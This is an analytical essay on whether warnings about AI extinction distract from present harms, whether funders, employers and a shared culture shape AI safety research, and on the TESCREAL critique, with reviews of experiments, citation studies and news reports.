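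In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Yew and Judge argue that companies can use safety techniques, such as alignment methods and tests of their own models, to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the companies control. A legislator who sees a company testing its models may decide that a law is unnecessary, even if the research behind the tests is sound. By the same reasoning, Congress might accept Amodei's evaluators as a substitute for a regulator. If legislators cite the evaluators' presence as a reason not to pass binding rules, that will be a clear example of what Yew and Judge describe. The arrangement will have helped oversight if the evaluators' reports lead to such rules.

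In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested a related claim, "information capture", which holds that an industry gains influence by flooding regulators with more technical material than anyone else can supply. They collected 2,664 public comments that businesses, universities, charities and others sent to American federal agencies about 40 proposed rules or requests for information on AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and more legal sources. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for information capture.

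The result is a useful check on a popular assumption, but counting citations doesn't measure influence. Tran and colleagues note that in earlier research on other industries, well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had a disproportionate effect on final rules. They also cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who warns against the opposite mistake of inferring capture just because a rule matches what one group wanted. Public comments are also the most visible channel of influence. Anthropic's draft bill went privately to a few congressional offices, and outsiders could compare it with the company's public statements only because someone gave a copy to the press.

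## Do warnings about extinction draw attention from present harms?

One of the most common accusations against the warnings is Sarah Shoker's complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention from harms such as the military use of AI. Lennard (2026) made the same accusation in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown. She declines to guess what the executives really believe, but argues that their warnings are "highly convenient" regardless, because the warnings let people avoid dealing with the harms that AI already causes. She also finds the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

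Other critics point to different harms. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* objects that speculation about machines escaping control "helps us avoid thinking about" machines that obey. Its example is Lavender, an AI tool that the Israeli army used to draw up kill lists in Gaza, according to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. A Los Angeles Times column, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), mentions job losses and the environmental damage from data centres. Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about current AI, takes many of its risks seriously, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he complains that a constant focus on the end of the world has made the situation worse.

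The accusation was already familiar in 2023, when a *Nature* editorial called the warnings "a magician's sleight of hand" (quoted in Price 2023, *Big Bang, Low Bar*). The phrase implies an intent to mislead, which some critics do allege. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that AI companies are "saying 'look over here'", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Lennard's argument depends only on the warnings drawing attention from present harms, whether or not anyone intends that.

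Warnings about extinction could draw attention from present harms in two ways. People who hear them might worry less about biased algorithms or lost jobs. Or legislatures, regulators, funders and newspapers might spend time and money on extinction that they would otherwise have spent on present harms, even if nobody's worries changed. A 2023 article in Scientific American made the second claim when it said that companies' research reports misdirected "regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

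Calling either shift a distraction assumes that extinction deserves less attention than it gets. Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the stakes make even a small chance of extinction worth attention. But this argument doesn't settle how a regulator should divide the time of its twenty staff.

### What alarming headlines do to readers

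Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about people's worries. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three online experiments, which they ran in February, May and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The researchers balanced the samples for gender and ideology and registered their hypotheses in advance.

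One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

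The table gives the average effect of reading the extinction headlines. Bold figures remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
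| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, so they had evidently absorbed what they read. All but one of the ratings for immediate harm also rose, though only the rise in the first study was significant. Those ratings should have fallen if fear of extinction crowded out other fears. In the third study, participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

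The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The third study did not replicate it, and its data make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. Still, the two results differ by more than would usually happen by chance. In the second study, half the participants were British and each participant rated one statement of each kind, whereas in the third, all were American and rated every statement. Either difference might matter, so the headlines may have slightly distracted some people.

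The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people care much less about present harms immediately afterwards. They can't show what years of such headlines do. Participants had also lived through the alarm about AI in 2023, so even the control group had probably heard warnings about extinction before.

Ratings also don't force participants to choose between the two kinds of harm. A participant could give both a nine, but someone with time to write only one letter to her senator has to pick a subject. The control group read nothing, so the study compared reading about extinction with not reading about AI at all. A newspaper may drop a story about a biased hiring program to run one about extinction, and readers who would have worried about the program may never hear of it.

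### The Distraction Argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, look mostly at companies and governments. They reconstruct what critics had said in the press as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
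- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

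Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it attracted investors and then alarmed people. They agree that AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played down the dangers of their products. Executives therefore don't need talk of extinction to be heard.

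Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That July, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about risks, which a company would have little reason to do if it found such warnings a useful distraction.

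Swoboda and colleagues draw their evidence on legislation mostly from California and the White House. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. They also cite Google searches, which showed steady or growing interest in AI ethics, and the continued funding of AI ethics organisations.

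They reject the second premise because attention to one risk can increase attention to others. But they accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased material from training data, for example, may reduce present harms but do nothing to prevent extinction. They conclude that the claims behind the Distraction Argument are largely unsupported.

This is a fair verdict on the case critics had made by 2024, but weaker evidence that no distraction occurred. Newsom's bills show that legislators had not forgotten present harms, but to find out whether they were distracted, someone would have to estimate how many such bills they would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. A bill can also take a legislature's time without becoming law, as SB 1047 did. And a few stories about Google and OpenAI can't show how companies usually talk. Risto Uuk, one of the co-authors, works for the Future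 of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. His job is a reason to check the choice of examples, although readers can judge the reasoning for themselves.

### What newspapers and governments attend to

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) give the critics' main reply to the experiments in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They accept that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the claim that extinction warnings distract individuals from present harms, but point out that talk of extinction could still affect agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

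A regulator might have 20 staff, all investigating unfair decisions by welfare software. If a minister moved 12 of them to testing models for loss of control after a wave of warnings about extinction, only 8 would still work on welfare software. The staff and the public could care about welfare claimants as much as before, so a survey of opinion would not reveal the change. But the minister might instead use the alarm to get money for 50 staff and assign 25 to welfare software. The share of staff working on it would fall by half, while their number would rise from 20 to 25. A critic therefore has to measure the total effort on present harms as well as the share of effort they receive.

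*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) argues more confidently that institutions neglect present harms. It describes a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the "mainly hypothetical issues" that concern some influential international initiatives, and it attributes the gap partly to private interests and geopolitics. Such a gap could exist even if warnings about extinction had not drawn attention from present harms, because those initiatives might never have taken up the documented harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee said exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

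Two teams have since measured how much attention newspapers and the American government give to different AI risks, though neither tested what causes the differences. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort the harms reported in 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Some articles reported several kinds of harm. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 percent of the articles. Economic risks, including lost jobs, appeared in about 25 percent, privacy in 13.6 percent, and discrimination and bias in 13 percent, but environmental harm appeared in only 1.9 percent.

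Extinction did not dominate this coverage, even though the period included the open letters of 2023. However, when the researchers checked how the model had sorted 1,060 harms, they found about 15 percent in plainly wrong categories. The sample also left out articles behind paywalls.

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent of articles against 6.8) and environmental harm less often (0.7 percent against 2.4). Right-leaning outlets may be less interested in the environment anyway, so these figures aren't clear evidence that one subject displaces the other. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a companion study of six countries by the same researchers, put socioeconomic and environmental risks in a single category, which received the most coverage. Because the two are combined, the study can't show whether newspapers neglect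 the environment.

More recent evidence on government comes from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which examined 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. A language model had recorded which risks each document mentioned and whether it set out detailed measures against them.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
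|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |

Privacy comes up almost five times as often as machines with goals of their own, so the government doesn't seem preoccupied with runaway AI. But AI safety researchers also worry about dangerous capabilities and weapons, and both come up more often than discrimination. So the answer depends partly on which topics a critic counts as talk of catastrophe.

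Environmental harm gets little attention in both studies. Federal documents mention it as often as they mention AI pursuing its own goals, but only two contain detailed measures against it, while ten contain detailed measures against AI pursuing its own goals. This fits the *Los Angeles Times* column's complaint about data centres better than it fits the general claim that present harms go unnoticed. But the neglect of environmental harm is not evidence that warnings about extinction drew attention away from it. Hung and colleagues suggest that governments find it hard to agree on who gains and who loses from AI. They also left out general laws, which may already cover pollution from data centres.

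Both studies end before the alarm of September 2026, when, according to the Los Angeles Times column, politicians rushed to propose laws and almost every news site covered the story. Researchers could count hearings, articles and grants on data centres, surveillance and biased algorithms before and after Coxon's post on 8 September, and compare the later figures with what the earlier trend predicted. If the totals fell below the trend while work on extinction grew, critics would have their first good evidence of displacement. A rise in the totals would probably mean that the alarm had drawn attention to AI's other harms as well.

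### Why distraction might not explain the warnings

If researchers found that warnings of extinction had reduced the time Congress spends on biased algorithms, Congress would have a good reason to change its timetable, but the finding would not explain why people give the warnings. A World Cup final pushes a tax scandal off the front page, yet nobody holds the tournament for that purpose. A minister might take advantage of the distraction by releasing embarrassing figures during the match, but his motives are not evidence of why people play football.

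A critic who claims that warnings about extinction persist because they distract from present harms needs evidence, as for any functional explanation, that the distraction helps sustain the warnings. One sign would be that AI companies funded and publicised researchers who talked only about extinction, but not equally alarmed researchers who also criticised data centres or military contracts.

Lennard's point about timing suggests another test. If company heads usually warned of catastrophe soon after bad publicity about their existing products, and seldom at other times, they would probably be using the warnings to distract from it. September 2026 is a poor example, because the executives spoke within days of Coxon's resignation, which explains the timing at least as well as the opposition to data centres does. A clear pattern over several years would support Bender's claim about what companies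 intend, and internal messages could settle it. Neither would explain why academics with no products to defend give the same warnings.

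## Do funders, employers and a shared culture decide what AI safety research studies?

Public warnings are a small part of what AI safety researchers produce. Most researchers work on experiments, papers and software that few legislators or journalists will see. Critics suspect that this work is biased too, because a few donors and companies fund it and the researchers share an unusual set of beliefs. Medicine has the best-developed method for checking such a suspicion, because drug companies have long funded trials of their own drugs.

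### How medicine measures a sponsor's influence

Most reports of clinical trials disclose who funded the trial, and trials of similar drugs often study the same question in similar ways. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that researchers can therefore group trials by sponsor and compare their outcomes to measure the effect of industry funding. They have published hundreds of these comparisons since the mid-1990s.

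In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Their review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, is called *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. It gives the results as risk ratios, which show how many times as often something happened in industry-sponsored studies as in the others. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

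| What happened | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The results favoured the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | Moderate |
| The overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | Low |
| The results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | Very low |
| The conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | – |

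If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The figure for harms comes from only four papers, and its range is too wide to be very informative.

Sponsored studies matched the others on most of the usual checks of method and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug. Lundh and colleagues conclude that these checks miss whatever causes the bias. One possible cause is the choice of comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another drug from the same company or with a different dose of the same drug. A trial of a new painkiller against a placebo can be flawless and still not show whether the painkiller is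 better than aspirin. Companies may also prefer to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, in which case part of the difference would reflect good judgement rather than bias.

The accusation against AI safety research mostly concerns its choice of subjects, and medicine has less evidence about that. The same article describes a study of health research projects sponsored by the food industry. Of these projects, 40 percent studied lack of exercise and only 10 percent studied highly processed food. Each project may have been sound, but someone who read them all would probably blame obesity on lack of exercise. To show that the sponsors caused this imbalance, researchers would also need the percentages for projects without food-industry money.

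### Why the method is hard to apply to AI safety

Nobody could repeat the Cochrane review on AI safety papers as they stand, because many can be published without disclosing who paid for the work. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) points out that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the leading conferences on language processing, does not require a conflict-of-interest statement. Researchers who submit to those conferences do have to declare their interests when they submit to academic journals.

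AI safety papers also address different questions. Trials of a blood-pressure drug all measure blood pressure, but one safety paper may test a model for deception while another proposes a way to supervise it. And it is often unclear which result a sponsor would want. A drug company wants its drug to work, but an AI company might want a test to show that its model is safe, so that it can sell the model, or that it is alarmingly capable, so that investors take notice. A critic who counts either result as biased will find bias whatever the test shows, so the critic has to say beforehand which result would suit the company.

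Researchers without a sponsor are also hard to find. An academic with no company money may depend on a donor whose fortune comes from technology, and one with neither source of funding may be unable to study the most advanced models, because companies control access to them.

A narrower comparison would be feasible. Company staff and outsiders can run the same kind of test on the same model, such as trying to trick it into explaining how to make a weapon. Researchers could collect pairs of these tests and check whether company staff report fewer successes, though they would need to allow for differences in skill, time and access. The result would show whether employers affect findings, but not whether they affect which tests people think of running.

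### Counting funders, citations and co-authors

Researchers have studied who funds papers, who writes them and whom they cite. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify their funders. The papers cover all of AI, not just safety. The share funded by industry rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. These are minimum figures, because authors sometimes forget to mention a funder, and companies can also help by providing computing power or data.

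Industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers with no declared funding. This doesn't mean that money buys citations. Companies can hire or fund researchers who are already prominent, and they release software and models that other people then have to cite. The correlation between type of funding and number of citations was only 0.133, which corresponds to less than 2 percent of the variation. (Gnewuch and Ruas give 13.3 percent, but the correlation has to be squared.)

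Gnewuch and Ruas also call industry-funded research "insular", the finding a critic would most like to use, but the pattern they found isn't specific to industry. Industry-funded papers cite one another about 2 percent more than average, and publicly funded and unfunded papers favour their own kind even more strongly. The figures suggest that researchers everywhere tend to cite people in similar circumstances.

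Bosten and Kleinberg looked at authors' employers in 58,687 papers on language processing. About 28 percent of the papers had at least one author who worked for a company, and by 2024 more than a third did. Across the whole period, the share was 35 percent at EMNLP, one of the field's top conferences, and 18 percent at workshops. Bosten and Kleinberg count every such paper as having a conflict of interest, which they define as an interest that could interfere with someone's judgement, whether or not it does. They did not examine whether company authors reached different conclusions, so their study shows only that there was an opportunity for bias.

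AI ethics research has similar ties to industry. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study of top-journal papers on AI's ethical and social implications, 59 percent of which had at least one author with financial links to large technology companies. Critics who dismiss research on catastrophe because of such links alone would also have to dismiss much of the research they would rather see.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They used keyword lists and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025, then mapped the co-authorships. Among authors with at least two papers, 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. A chain of five or fewer co-authors connected only 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety researcher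 and one ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors, the figure was 21.5 percent.

The two fields are therefore separate, but less sharply than the paper suggests. Roytburg and Miller stress that contact between them depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest routes from one field to the other. But when the field labels are shuffled, the same authors still lie on 53 percent of the routes. Most academic networks have hubs like these, whatever their members think of one another. Also, 51 percent of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two camps ignore each other's subjects.

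None of these counts establishes a motive. Cardiologists seldom write papers with dermatologists, but that doesn't show that they have an interest in neglecting skin disease. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the divide comes from disputes over distraction and over the vagueness of ethicists' recommendations, but separate training, conferences and departments could produce the same pattern.

Critics would learn more by comparing what researchers publish before and after they join a company, as Bosten and Kleinberg propose. But a linguist who moves to a company with enormous computers will probably start studying enormous models simply because she now can. A more revealing test would compare subjects that need the same equipment but differ in how welcome they are to her employer. If she dropped the unwelcome subjects and kept the rest, pressure or tact would explain the change better than access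 to computers.

### A field with its own schools and prizes

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues looked for influence in a different place, the habits of the people who do the research. Their study, which they circulated in 2023 and published in 2024, describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. As Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, summarises it, they examined four channels through which the community sustains itself:

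- career advice and web forums, which bring in newcomers and keep members talking to one another;
- forecasting, in which members estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be;
- research papers on AI safety;
- prize competitions, which pay people to work on questions that the organisers have chosen.

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and decides to work on the risks of AI. She takes a job at a company that builds language models and reads safety papers on the community's forums in her spare time. Nobody has lied to her or pressured her. But a classmate who found *Superintelligence* silly would have left the group after a week, so a survey of AI safety researchers would not include him.

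This describes well how people enter the field, and it gives outsiders a reason to treat agreement within it with some caution, but it doesn't show that the community is wrong. Economists also have shared textbooks, prizes and a job market that rewards certain questions. AI safety was more unusual in developing much of this outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the field avoided academia's drawbacks this way, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. One of these could be the need to convince reviewers who don't already sympathize with the field's concerns.

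Since then, a large part of the field has moved into ordinary academic conferences. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Serena Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Over that period, safety papers rose from 34 (0.5 percent of the total) to 1,282 (6.4 percent), and in 2025 they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. About 97 percent of the safety papers appeared at general conferences on machine learning and language processing, whose reviewers come from the whole discipline.

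Few of these papers are mainly about the dangers one would expect a doomsday movement to study. Of 2,182 safety papers, 72 percent were about the inner workings of models (761 papers), attacking models to find their weaknesses (422) or training them to behave as intended (398). Only 28 dealt mainly with scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or keeping control of an untrustworthy model. Silva left out preprints, workshops and company reports, where more of that work may appear, and someone who fears extinction might study a model's inner workings for that reason. Still, if a shared creed determines what gets into the main conferences, it does so very indirectly.

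Commercial influence fits the list of subjects somewhat better, since a company needs models that follow instructions and resist attack. But convenience fits the list too. A graduate student can attack a freely available model on a modest budget and get numerical results, and 94 percent of the safety papers relied on automated measurements. Testing whether a future system would seize power is much harder.

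### Dependence on a few donors

AI safety has few main private donors, and some organisations depend heavily on one of them, as Redwood Research does on Coefficient Giving. AI research as a whole has many more sources of money. In Gnewuch and Ruas's citation data, the most frequent public or charitable funder, the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, accounted for only 3 percent of the acknowledgements.

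When a few donors fund most of a field, their honest opinions have unusual power. A researcher whose work one funder thinks is hopeless can apply elsewhere if the field has fifty funders, but if it has only three, and they all talk to the same advisers, she may have to change her subject. This can happen even if the donors only want to spend their money well. New money from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's co-founders will increase the number of large donors, but it will also tie more of the field's income to two companies. A critic should therefore watch which subjects lose support, as well as how much money arrives.

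The collapse of the FTX Future Fund provides a rough natural experiment. In 2022 the fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave large sums to projects on the long-term future, many of them connected with AI. It dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt late that year. Ahmed and colleagues found the community still thriving afterwards, and Silva counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024, so the field's growth did not depend on his money. This is weak evidence about donors in general, because other donors remained and ChatGPT was making language models a popular research subject. It would be more informative to study whether the fund's former grantees changed subjects once they needed money from someone else.

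### Pressure from employers

An employer, unlike a donor, can close a team, block a paper or dismiss its authors. The best-documented examples concern OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there had been a "chilling effect" on people at the company who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. He also said that its communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

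OpenAI has also repeatedly reorganised its safety work. According to TNW, it promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power in 2023, then dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. A fourth case, covered in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), is disputed. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had divided its Preparedness team's work among other groups. A spokesperson replied that the company had not disbanded the team and that its research leaders all reported to the head of safety.

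On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides. OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and say the company put its own interests before safety. Korbak understood the complaint to be about the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and considered talking to METR part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals was discouraging open disagreement over safety.

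Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. It would help to know whether OpenAI dismissed or only warned employees who passed on equally sensitive information about something other than safety. Dismissals would support its account, and warnings would support the researchers' account. Whichever account is right, an engineer who believes her colleagues lost their jobs for being frank with an evaluator will choose her words more carefully.

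If these cases do show employer pressure, they count against the idea that companies encourage research on catastrophe because it makes their products look powerful. The teams that lost their independence were looking for severe risks, and Kokotajlo complained that people found it hard to publish such work. A company that shapes research in this way would make its staff's findings less alarming than the evidence warrants. Its warnings would then be more believable than its reassurances, as with the inspector who works for the dams' owner.

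### The TESCREAL thesis

The most ambitious explanation of the field's agenda is about ancestry. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian who used to belong to one of the movements in question, published it in 2024. They ask why so many people want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could match or exceed human abilities across the board. Their answer is a "bundle" of seven movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL. In a conversation that Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* transcribes, Torres describes them roughly as follows:

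- **Transhumanism** holds that people should use technology to enhance the human body and mind radically.
- **Extropianism** was the first organised transhumanist movement and flourished in the early 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism** expects an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses humanity.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, adds the colonisation and re-engineering of space.
- **Rationalism** tries to improve how people reason and decide.
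- **Effective altruism** tries to do as much good as possible, using evidence and calculation.
- **Longtermism** gives great moral weight to the distant future and the enormous number of people who may live in it.

Torres traces transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenicists. In this account, the first wave of eugenics tried to improve the population by controlling who had children, and a second wave, from the 1970s on, turned to genetic engineering and other new technologies. Some eugenicists had meanwhile suggested going beyond the best possible humans to create a superior species. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres conclude that the values behind the pursuit of AGI are rooted in this tradition. They argue that attitudes such as racism and ableism therefore remain widespread among people who want to build AGI. They say these people then produce systems that harm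 marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps them evade accountability.

The thesis applies both to people who warn about AI and to people who want to build it quickly. Torres says the two camps share a vision of digital minds spreading through space and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Gebru's complaint is partly about money. She says that ten years earlier she could avoid these people, but now they are at the forefront of AI funding and get in the way of her work.

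### Whether the seven belong together

Ozy Brennan accepts part of this in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agreeing that debates in Silicon Valley depend on assumptions that outsiders may not notice, such as that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both share these assumptions. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

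Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a debate as a creed that everyone in it holds. An effective altruist may worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Torres's favourite example is Nick Bostrom, who has ties to nearly all seven movements, but a founder's biography is little evidence of what a 25-year-old who studies how language models store facts believes. To show that the bundle describes AI safety researchers, someone would have to ask a large sample of them which of the seven sets of beliefs they hold. If most held five or six, the bundle would describe them accurately, but if most held one or two, in varying combinations, it would describe only a few prominent people.

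Brennan also argues that Torres and longtermists disagree mainly about facts. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about the climate. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it," Brennan writes. That is true when the estimated danger is large and near, because people don't need a theory about future generations to fear for their own children. But the philosophy does matter when the risk is small. Brennan cites an estimate that climate change has a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction, and says that a longtermist who took this seriously should consider banning aeroplanes for a while, whereas other people should give the climate only a little more priority than they do now. So longtermism could affect which of several unlikely catastrophes a donor pays researchers to study.

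Longtermism does not determine what people conclude about AI. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, observes that longtermism can lead people to criticise AI as an existential risk or to pursue AGI as necessary for humanity's future. People who disagree about longtermism can also support similar policies. Torres rejects it and, by Brennan's account, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

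### What the ancestry of an idea can prove

Several kinds of claim run together in the TESCREAL thesis, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The seven movements share members and ideas. | Historical | Writings, friendships and shared offices. The evidence is good for leading figures. |
| Eugenicists developed transhumanism. | Historical | Their own publications. |
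| These ideas drive the pursuit of AGI. | Causal | Signs that companies would not pursue AGI for profit alone. |
| Discriminatory attitudes persist in the field because of its ancestry. | Causal | Higher rates than in comparable professions, especially among people closest to the movements. |
| Talk of safety helps companies to evade accountability. | Causal | Cases in which such talk led someone to drop an investigation or a law. |
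| Researchers therefore overrate the danger of AI. | Needs further premises | Proof that their belief rests on the ancestry and not on independent evidence. |

The historical claims are the strongest. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Torres has also documented offensive views among prominent members of the movements, including leading longtermists who cited the work of Charles Murray approvingly. Torres says of such views that "once you start looking for them, they show up everywhere", but looking for them is a poor way to find out how common they are. A search through the archives of a large law firm or a physics department would probably turn up ugly remarks too. Supporting the claim requires measuring how common these views are in the movements and among people of similar age,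 sex and education who work on something else.

Profit is an obvious alternative explanation for the pursuit of AGI. A machine that could do most paid work would be extremely valuable, so investors would want one even if nobody had ever heard of cosmism. A more modest historical claim is still plausible. The movements may explain why some people believed in AGI early, when most experts didn't take it seriously, and early believers founded companies that now lead the field.

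Calling AI safety a descendant of eugenics and leaving the audience to draw its own conclusion is guilt by association, and treating that descent as a refutation would be the genetic fallacy. The origin does matter if AI safety still relies on a eugenic premise, which Gebru and Torres could show by finding an argument in the field that fails without one. The central argument for the danger of AI, as Häggström sets it out, requires that a machine could outdo people at gaining power, but not that some people are worth more than others or that a single number can rank them. Plans for a "posthuman" future are more open to this criticism, because anyone who wants to create superior beings has to say what makes them superior.

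### A test of whose harm counts

Silva builds on the TESCREAL thesis and also tests a claim about research directly. The test comes from the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as if he were all of humanity. Silva reasons that a field with this habit would count a threat to "humanity" as a catastrophe and harm to Black people as mere bias. Silva usefully states in advance what evidence would count against this claim, such as a rise in research on race at the general conferences alongside the rise in safety research.

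No such rise appeared. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in the abstract and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Across both fields, 254 papers focused on race. Ethics conferences published 55 percent of these but only 2.5 percent of all the papers in the study. Only three of the 254 described racial harm in safety terms.

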